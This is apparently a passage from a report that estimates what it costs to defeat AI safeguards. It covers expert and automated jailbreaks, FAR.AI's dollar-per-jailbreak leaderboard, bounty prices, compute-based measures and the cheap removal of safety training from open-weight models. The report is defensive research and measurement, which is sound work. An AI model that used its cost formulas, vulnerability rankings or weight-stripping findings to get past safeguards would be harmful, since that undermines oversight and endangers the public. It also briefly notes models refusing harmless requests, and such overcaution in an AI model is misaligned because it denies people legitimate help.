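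The commenter's main example was a demonstration in which researchers got a Claude model to give instructions for a chemical weapon. Another participant pointed out that the demonstration had not tested Anthropic's strengthened protections, which covered only biological weapons at the time. This participant guessed that getting help with dangerous pathogens would be much harder, especially with the classifiers of 2026, and asked for evidence to the contrary.

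A member of the team behind the demonstration confirmed the correction and gave some evidence. The team had later found a way past the biology filters as well, which Anthropic patched after the team reported it. Finding the bypass took about 40 person-hours and produced a general method that could extract information in a range of settings. The researcher didn't know how likely more such flaws were.

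The commenter's argument hardly changes if getting past the safeguard takes 40 hours instead of 10. A weapons project that takes one person a year requires about 2,000 hours, so 10 hours adds 0.5% to the work and 40 hours adds 2%. A 2% increase is a minor inconvenience, provided the attacker can do the extra work.

That proviso is the weak point, because the 40 hours were worked by people who break safeguards professionally, and a biologist with no such experience can't match them by working an extra week. A group that already includes a skilled jailbreaker would face little more than the 2%. A lone novice might need hundreds of hours, or might fail however long they worked. The exchange contains no evidence on novices. The bounty programmes did include newcomers, and their results suggest that most people who try for a few dozen hours fail.

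Other replies raised two difficulties that the count of hours leaves out. The first is that finding even a narrow jailbreak takes many failed queries, which the provider's monitoring might detect. The 40-hour team presumably had little reason to fear detection, since it meant to report what it found, whereas someone building a weapon risks exposing the whole project. The second is that novices have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The commenter conceded the point about the chemical demonstration and promised to think further, but the estimate of 75% was not settled in the thread.

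### AI as the attacker

If attacks are limited mainly by skill, their cost depends on whether an AI system can supply that skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) is the largest study of this question. The researchers removed the safeguards from 22 open models so that they would carry out attacks, then used them to try to jailbreak 29 target models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker used up to four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method.

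They measured the capability of both sides with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that jailbreaking draws on the same understanding of people as persuasion does.

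For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores and followed an S-shaped curve. An attacker far stronger than its target nearly always succeeds, one far weaker nearly always fails, and success changes fastest in between. To fit the curve, Panfilov and colleagues converted every percentage *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gap is the attacker's log-odds on the test minus the target's, and the typical curve across their targets is:

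log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the scores are equal, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. To forecast the fate of human red-teamers, the researchers assumed a person who would score 89.8% on the test and never improve. Putting that person into the formula against increasingly capable targets gives these results:

| Target's score on MMLU-Pro | Predicted success of the human attacker |
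|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | under 1% |

On this forecast, people lose their ability to jailbreak models soon after the models overtake them, even if developers don't increase their relative effort on safety.

AISI found that a model's capability barely predicts its robustness (R² = 0.097). The figure comes from a competition AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which participants found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, report an R² of 0.83 for the relation between a target's capability and the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it.

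The results disagree partly because the attackers were different. The strongest attacker in the 600 pairs scored only about 62% on MMLU-Pro, so the most capable targets were far more capable than any of their attackers. AISI's attacks came from people, who could study a model, learn from one another and try something new, and AISI selected its test set from the attacks they submitted. A target can resist a weak model's attacks and still be vulnerable to the best attacks from a large group of people.

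The rest comes from how much developers had invested in safety. Panfilov and colleagues calculated their 0.83 after leaving out four early models in Meta's Llama series, which were much harder to break than expected from their test scores. They suspect Meta's safety training was the reason, since the Llama 2 models were known for refusing even harmless requests and one Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. AISI likewise describes a company's effort as mattering more than a model's intelligence. The capability curve fits best where developers have made similar efforts, and the efforts of the six providers AISI compared differed greatly.

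AISI notes that upgrading a model without upgrading the classifier that monitors it may make the whole system easier to break, because the stronger model may understand conversations that the weaker classifier can't.

The forecast about human attackers is therefore the least secure part of the study. It assumes an attacker whose skill never changes, but Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that real people keep learning and reuse tricks from one request on others. They also acknowledge that people might try methods beyond the four in the study, and that a general test is only a proxy for skill at attack or defence. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. A handful of badly written questions could account for much of the difference between 95% and 99% on a multiple-choice test, yet the formula treats that difference as larger than the one between 80% and 95%.

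In AISI's experience, the best human attackers were still breaking leading models in 2026, so the forecast does not yet describe them. This doesn't refute the curve, because AISI's experts have also kept improving.

The curve is more worrying for models already in use, because their scores stay fixed while new open models keep improving. The best freely available attacker gains on them every few months, so the fixed-system cost should fall for a system that nobody updates, even if no human has a new idea. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise companies to retest their existing models whenever someone releases a much stronger open one. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months on AISI's cyber tasks, so an attacker who uses AI may never face the wide gap that the forecast predicts for an unaided human.

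Results from 2026 show that automation has mostly made experts more productive rather than replaced them. AISI's automated attack beat the best-defended systems in February, but only after specialists had spent months developing it. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system also relied on automated tools, and in FAR.AI's tests an experienced red-teamer's choices did far better than random ones. No frontier model working alone found a universal jailbreak for a well-protected rival model in any of these cases. Such a result would be the clearest sign that expert hours were no longer the main cost.

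### How little skill real offenders needed

Red-teamers are employed to attack the hardest targets, while criminals can choose easier ones. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat-intelligence group at the technology company Cisco, gives unusually direct evidence of what criminals do. It draws on prompt histories and other files that hackers accidentally left exposed online, and covers people who used AI tools to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns and search for security flaws. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), most of the models they used were closed.

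Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the files. Across models and platforms, most of the hackers got what they wanted with simple, unverified claims that their work was legitimate. When a model did refuse, the refusal often came too late or made little difference. One person controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted software to flood websites with traffic from them. The model's repeated objections came only after it had produced the basic tool. Another person was refused and then finished the task on a model without safeguards, which shows why the cost of an attack depends on the cheapest route available.

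Nick Biasini, a technical leader at Talos, told Axios that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection", but that the models also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A company that blocked every request to find vulnerabilities would lose those customers, so a low cost of attacking a model's safeguards on cybersecurity is partly a commercial choice.

These files can't provide a success rate, because Talos collected them from people careless enough to expose their own records, and more careful hackers might also use better jailbreaks. The files concern cybercrime, so they don't show what it takes to get past a biology classifier. They do show that much real misuse required almost no jailbreaking skill, and that measuring how long experts take to break safeguards on the best-defended subject reveals little about such misuse.

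Skill mattered much more once the model complied. Talos reports that novices could assemble malicious programs that technically worked but struggled to improve or repair them, while advanced users built highly effective systems for breaking into networks and finding unknown flaws. Talos judged one French-speaking operator to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer. This person used AI for much of the development and turned public research about a known flaw into a system that scanned 9,180 computers and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them.

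Anthropic has evidence that AI is narrowing this difference in skill. Its report *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out the later stages of an intrusion, such as moving through a network after breaking in, for people who could not do this themselves.

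The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a count of techniques doesn't measure how well someone used them. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by building systems that had the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision, and Talos describes its advanced users similarly. Anthropic's sample also includes only people it caught and had enough detail to classify, so it may be missing the most careful users.

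Being caught may also be only a small setback for some offenders. According to Axios, some of the hackers in Cisco's files appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from businesses. When a provider closes a stolen account, the business can no longer use it, but the hacker loses only the time it takes to steal another.

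## Money and computing for attacks through a provider's interface

An attacker who lacks skill can pay for more attempts instead, and providers' published prices make the cost of those attempts easy to estimate. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives the most detailed dollar figures so far for attacks on hosted models.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they tested a sample of 1,500 against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The software drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

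The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber threats. Testing every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million queries, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests.

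| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average fees per universal jailbreak (random search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

For Grok and Gemini, the average is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

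The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones, but both mostly succeeded against the same models in the same domains. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer can therefore find most of its models' weak points with a cheap random search.

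The launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates one result. According to the post, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average price of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Attacks from the random search tended to work in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

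The counts are more likely too low than too high. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgements, the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would need to get real answers to about 98% of requests to score 75%. The rates probably vary, but some attacks that scored just below the threshold must actually have met it.

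FAR.AI also tested some of the models' predecessors and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains. A new release can therefore raise the cost of an attack in one domain and leave it low in others.

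FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but on November 11, 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still showed the July results. For newer models, the nearest equivalent is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average to break Neon's safeguards once and about 71 to break Astra's. These numbers can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because a single break is much less than a universal jailbreak.

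### The cost of finding one jailbreak

The averages of $58 and $278 come from a search that carried on after its first success, whereas an attacker may need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who stops at the first reliable one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose each attempt costs $0.02. The attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then makes 95 more attempts with each surviving candidate, 103 in all, to confirm that it is universal. FAR.AI chose 103 so that an attack with a true success rate of 75% would have at most a 5% chance of passing as better than that, while one with a true rate of 85% would have an 80% chance of passing. If 5% of candidates survive the first test, the average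 candidate takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts.

If one candidate in 50 turns out to be universal, the attacker tries about 50. Finally, suppose the successful attacks resemble one another enough to make the correction 2. The estimate is then:

$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50

An attacker who skipped the short test and tried every candidate 103 times would pay $206. In FAR.AI's own estimates, the short test cuts the cost by a factor of about five to eleven.

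The correction depends on how many techniques the successful attacks share. Ten completely different attacks would give a correction of 1, and ten identical ones would give 10. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one weakness in ten versions. But the correction overstates the cost for an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool. If one candidate in 50 works, that attacker tries about 50 on average, however similar the successful ones are. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with other tools, who may lack the idea the successful attacks share.

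| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of domains by cost. Grok's average fee per jailbreak was lowest in cybersecurity, at $24, but by this estimate cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. One possible reason is that many of its cybersecurity jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas.

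The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, but the dollar amounts varied widely. Gemini's median estimate ranged from $285 to $3,300 when they varied the length of the short test from zero to 30 attempts. Raising the threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" lowered the estimated cost, because confirming a very reliable attack takes fewer attempts. Real attackers should not expect to pay less for a better jailbreak, so the estimates are more useful for ranking models than for budgeting an attack.

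### What "more than $14,200" means

If no attack works, the estimated number of candidates an attacker must try, and therefore the estimated cost, has no upper limit. FAR.AI therefore calculates a minimum with the "rule of three", which says that after *n* failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, for example, fewer than three attacks in 1,000 are likely to work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. The resulting cost is a censored observation, like the hours of red-teaming that ended without a jailbreak.

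The $14,200 figure works as a common cut-off rather than a separate estimate for each model, so it can't show which of the unbroken models is strongest. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other two models in biology, although providers charge different prices. It is also the same with and without the short test, even though trying every candidate 103 times ought to cost far more.

This figure is also a minimum only for the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If one attack in 333 works, an attacker has roughly a 10% chance of finding a working attack among the first 33, for about a tenth of the average cost.

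The minimum also covers only attacks like those in FAR.AI's pool, which are all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because running them against every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. AISI's automated attack, which beat Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in fees, is adaptive. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, also says in Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI's test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August, less than a month after the test, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

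The estimates also leave out the cost of building tools, even though a week of an engineer's pay would exceed the highest finite figure in the table, $581. The formula doesn't include the cost of losing accounts either. The search in the worked example would send more than 600 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, which a provider's monitoring might well detect.

### The Minimal Standard

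FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the techniques in FAR.AI's pool, alone or in combination, reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose techniques that other developers already defend against using publicly described methods. It recommends defence in depth, including monitors that read a model's reasoning.

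The best argument for the standard is that the search is cheap. If an outsider can find 63 universal jailbreaks for about $3,650, the developer can find them for the same amount and fix them first, so the expense of testing is no excuse for not doing so.

Fixing them may cost much more. The launch post describes security as "a choice, not a limit of technology", but Timm and colleagues also note that the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of work. Stricter filters block more legitimate requests too. The leaderboard doesn't measure this, so a model that refused everything would rank at the top.

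FAR.AI stresses that passing the standard is weak evidence of security, because the test omits adaptive attacks. A failure is stronger evidence that a model is insecure, because an attacker can break it with the same cheap, public techniques that worked in the test.

### Measuring computing power

Changes in dollar fees don't always reflect changes in safeguards. If a provider halves its prices, an attack costs half as much even though the safeguards haven't changed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the arithmetic operations an attack requires.

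They mainly criticize the usual practice of reporting how many harmful requests an attack gets a model to answer within a fixed number of queries. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten queries reports a 100% attack success rate for both. The number of queries isn't a fair measure of effort either, because a step in one kind of attack can take far more computing than a step in another. Published comparisons often don't hold the number of queries constant. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations keep each attack's original settings, so one attack may have had a much larger budget than another.

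A simple correction is to divide the average effort per request by the success rate, as *TRACE* (2026) does. An attack that uses five queries per request and succeeds on 20% of requests needs 25 queries per success, while one that uses 50 queries per request and succeeds on half needs 100, despite its higher success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead lowers an attack's score the more queries it uses. With the setting used in its experiments, though, a successful attack that uses its whole budget still scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

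Ehghaghi and colleagues keep more detail by plotting a risk-compute curve, with the average computing used per request on the horizontal axis and the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded so far on the vertical axis. They estimate the computing for each query as about 2 × *N* × *L* operations, where *N* is the model's number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens it processes. An 8-billion-parameter model handling 250 tokens takes about 4 trillion operations. They then add the computing for any second model that helps with the attack and for the model that grades the answers. As a single figure for comparison, they use the amount of computing at which the curve reaches 50%, and they record it as infinite if the curve never reaches 50%.

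Researchers tested ten small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, against three kinds of attack: ready-made wordings, repeated rewriting by a second AI model, and a mathematical search that needs the target's weights. All three got an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training to comply with every request. But the search needed 59.3 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while ready-made wordings needed 9.2 trillion.

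The curves also showed changes during training. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, published versions from successive stages. Attacks with ready-made wordings needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests after the model had learned from example answers, but only 25.7 trillion after two further stages of training. Further training by the developer can therefore reduce the computing needed to beat a safeguard.

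Larger models are easier to break than the increase in computing needed to attack them suggests. With the mathematical search, reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as much computing on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. Most of that increase arises because the larger model, at about 15 times the size, needs about 15 times as much computing for each query. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more resistant, and the search did succeed on fewer requests, 73% against 99%. But with ready-made wordings, the computing needed rose less than threefold and the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

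Plotting attack success against spending shows whether spending more would help an attacker. When the researchers ran the search on a tiny open model and copied the resulting text to a larger one, success rose quickly to about 15% and then levelled off. In another test, which used repeated rewriting, a model with extra safety training was easier to break than the original when the attacker spent little, but harder when the attacker spent more. The extra training also protected some subjects better than others. Attacks on harassment, the best protected subject, cost about five times as much as attacks on cybercrime.

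These ratios are large, but the sums involved are tiny. A full test of 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor with ready-made wordings or rewriting, and three to ten hours with the mathematical search. If the processor rented for $2 an hour, each request would cost about a cent for the cheaper attacks and at most 10 cents for the search. Those computing costs alone would not deter anyone. The study did not test frontier hosted models or attacks adapted to a particular defence, so its main contribution to forecasting is a method that others could repeat on larger models each year.

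### Bounties as prices

Developers put a price on jailbreaks when they offer rewards for them. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in the programme that tested its prototype classifiers, and later up to $25,000 for one that beat an updated version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but required answers to only five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026).

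Rewards can rise for reasons other than jailbreaks becoming harder to find. OpenAI may care more about finding them as its models become more dangerous, or may want to attract better applicants. The tasks also changed, so the payments don't form a consistent series.

A payout also doesn't equal the cost of discovering a jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest from February 2025 in which 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with separate jailbreaks for different levels. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. If the participants had spent ten hours each and valued their time at $50 an hour (invented figures), their labour would have been worth about $170,000, most of it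 from people who won nothing. The winners may have spent far less than they received, and a reward also pays for things a criminal doesn't supply, such as a written report and a promise of confidentiality.

An unclaimed prize is also weaker evidence of a high attack cost than it may seem. Suppose a skilled researcher expects a 20% chance of being first and having the jailbreak accepted for a $25,000 prize. The attempt is worth $5,000 to the researcher, or 50 hours at $100 an hour. If the work looks likely to take longer, the researcher has no financial reason to start, and the prize would go unclaimed even if a jailbreak would cost $10,000 to find.

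The rules may also keep some capable people out. OpenAI selects participants and judges submissions by criteria that, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it doesn't publish. They suggest that the confidentiality agreements may already be keeping some capable red-teamers away. An unclaimed prize therefore shows only that nobody who accepted the terms found a qualifying jailbreak with the effort the prize made worthwhile. Outsiders may not learn that someone has claimed it, because the agreements cover the findings.

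Bounties exist mainly where safeguards are already strong. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone but pays nothing. A list of bounties would therefore give a price of zero for several kinds of jailbreak, even though some are much harder to find than others.

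Rewards for other security work are a loose guide to how much companies value jailbreaks. OpenAI's general programme for security flaws pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, more than three times the biology reward (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Gray Swan offers $300,000 in total for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Because many attacks share that pool, the total doesn't give a price for any one of them.

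Payments for jailbreaks would be easier to compare if developers graded jailbreaks on the same scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale. It covers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). If developers tied their rewards to such a scale, a change in the reward for a given grade would better indicate a change in how hard it is to find a jailbreak of that grade.

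### Costs by generation of attack

The table below lists the main figures for attacks through an interface. Each row begins with either the year that type of attack appeared or the date of the test.

| Date | Kind of attack | Target | Known cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ready-made wordings | Small open models, tested in 2026 | About 1 cent of computing per request | 50–100% of requests broken within ten queries |
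| 2024 | Red-teamers working for a bounty | Anthropic's prototype classifiers | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| February 2025 | Public contest | A model protected by Anthropic's classifiers | $55,000 in prizes, plus unpaid time | One universal jailbreak and one nearly universal |
| February 2026 | Automated adaptive attack | Anthropic's classifiers | About $330 in fees, after months of specialist work | Classifiers beaten |
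| July 2026 | Random combinations of mostly public techniques | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | $58 and $278 in fees per jailbreak | 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks |
| July 2026 | The same combinations | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 in fees, if one exists | No universal jailbreak |

The figures don't form a trend, because the targets and the standards of success change from row to row. Only the two rows for July 2026 share a method, and they show a difference between companies at a single date. The best evidence of change over time is still the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours that Davies describes.

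Recorded fees for successful attacks were low. Against the best-defended models, most of the known cost was the labour of specialists who invented or automated the attacks. Cheaper computing or access would therefore do little to reduce the cost of breaking those models, but software that took over the specialists' work could reduce it a great deal.

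## Removing safeguards from a model whose weights are public

Since 2023, researchers have reported what it costs to remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The cost is so low that some developers of open-weight models are now looking for safeguards that retraining can't cheaply undo.

### What removal has cost since 2023

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 on a single graphics processor (GPU). The retrained models refused harmful instructions far less often.

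A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported a cost of under $245 for removing the safeguards from a hosted model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training models to refuse. About $180 paid for preparing examples. The remaining $63 or so was the training fee, which the researchers estimated from the price of a smaller model.

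Later studies measure attacks in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper about defending models against harmful retraining, reports that the attacks it tested took 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, each would cost less than $6.

| Date | Model | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under $200 | Far fewer refusals |
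| November 2023 | GPT-4, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Under $245, partly estimated | Protections removed |
| July 2024 | Open models that score about as well as Llama 3 8B | Minutes of GPU time | Safety training removed |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service | $17 to $38 in fees | Harmless training data; safeguards held |
| August 2025 | Open models with refusal training | 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours | Models retrained for harmful use |
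| August 2025 | A model with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered training data | About 34 GPU-hours | Safeguard held |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, for offensive cyber tasks | Nothing | Safeguards did not block the work |

The figure for 2024 comes from *Badllama 3* (2024), which estimates that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. These estimates make the fall look steeper than it was because they compare models with similar test scores rather than similar sizes, going from 65 billion parameters in 2022 to 8 billion in 2024. The 2022 estimate is also extrapolated from the compute used to teach a small model to follow instructions, not to remove its safeguards.

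Refusal training is cheap to remove because it changes so little of the model. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom *Deep Ignorance* quotes, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. Removing the wrapper should therefore give the attacker a model nearly as capable as the original.

The prices cover computing, fees and some student labour, but not the expertise of the machine-learning researchers who did the work. Most attackers don't need that expertise, because one person can retrain a model and post the result for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An attacker who is content with one of those only has to download it. AISI's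 figure of 20 minutes for jailbreaking an open-weight model applies to attackers who take the slower route of doing it themselves.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, describes removal as far cheaper when the weights are public than through a provider's fine-tuning service. The 2023 prices of $200 and $245 are too close to offer much support for this. The paper also says that removal is irreversible once the weights are public, which is more important because a provider can change its service afterwards.

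OpenAI seems to have added protections against losing safeguards to its fine-tuning service. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (June 2025) reports fees of $17.42 and $37.95 for training versions of GPT-4o mini on two ordinary, harmless datasets. Such training can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but GPT-4o mini's answers became less harmful, unlike those of the open models in the same study. The service's log also recorded a safety evaluation. These fees don't give a new price for removing safeguards, because the researchers were not trying to remove them.

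### The models of 2026

Several of the leading open models of 2026 had few safeguards to remove, at least in cybersecurity. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when the model was released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit for a software flaw, because the wording of those tasks was not malicious.

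AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions refusals only from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally declined a task but complied within a few repeat attempts. TechInformed reports that when UK and US government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

GLM-5.2 does decline some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI stresses that its results measure only how well the safeguards withstand prompting, and that anyone who hosts the model can circumvent them, but it doesn't estimate what that would cost. The older studies allow a rough guess. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model, so if the cost of removing safeguards rises in proportion to size, it would be $8,000 for K3, compared with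 $200 for Llama 2 in 2023. The true figure could be well below that, since K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token and computing has become cheaper. But a model that large needs many processors working together, which takes more engineering skill than a job on a single GPU.

Even $8,000 would be a small obstacle if only one person in the world had to pay it. To protect an open-weight model for long, a developer needs a safeguard that costs much more to remove.

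### Counting tamper resistance

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance, the amount of retraining a safeguard withstands, in training steps. In each step, the attacker runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly.

The amount of work in a step varies, though. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens. A study that used one short passage per step could report the same number of steps after doing less than a hundredth of the training. Some attacks also adjust only 1% or 2% of a model's parameters. *Token Buncher* notes that these attacks tend to take more steps but a similar number of GPU-hours. GPU-hours are therefore a fairer measure than steps, and they can be converted directly into money.

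Studies of tamper resistance also differ in their attacks and tests, which *TamperBench* (2026) calls a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It introduces a common set of tests and reports the results of nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. Until most researchers use a similar common set, a claim that one safeguard resists ten times as many steps as another may reflect differences between the tests more than differences between the safeguards.

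### Filtering the training data

Data filtering has produced the largest known gain by any of these measures. *Deep Ignorance* reports that attackers could undo earlier safeguards in several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, while its filtered models resisted 10,000 steps.

The researchers used software to flag any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In one version, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones in the training data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text.

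The attack then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text they had missed. This took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours, which costs about $100 at $3 an hour. One published estimate is $200, which implies nearly $6 an hour. The safeguard withstood this attack, so breaking it would cost more. A rough upper limit is the cost of repeating the training from the start on all 550 billion tokens, which at the same pace would take about 61,000 GPU-hours and cost $184,000. Restoring the missing knowledge by retraining would therefore cost somewhere between $100 and $184,000.

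Filtering was also more durable in ordinary use than the alternatives. When the researchers trained the models on harmless encyclopaedia text, the filtered models learned nothing new about dangerous biology. The same training quickly undid a rival method, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

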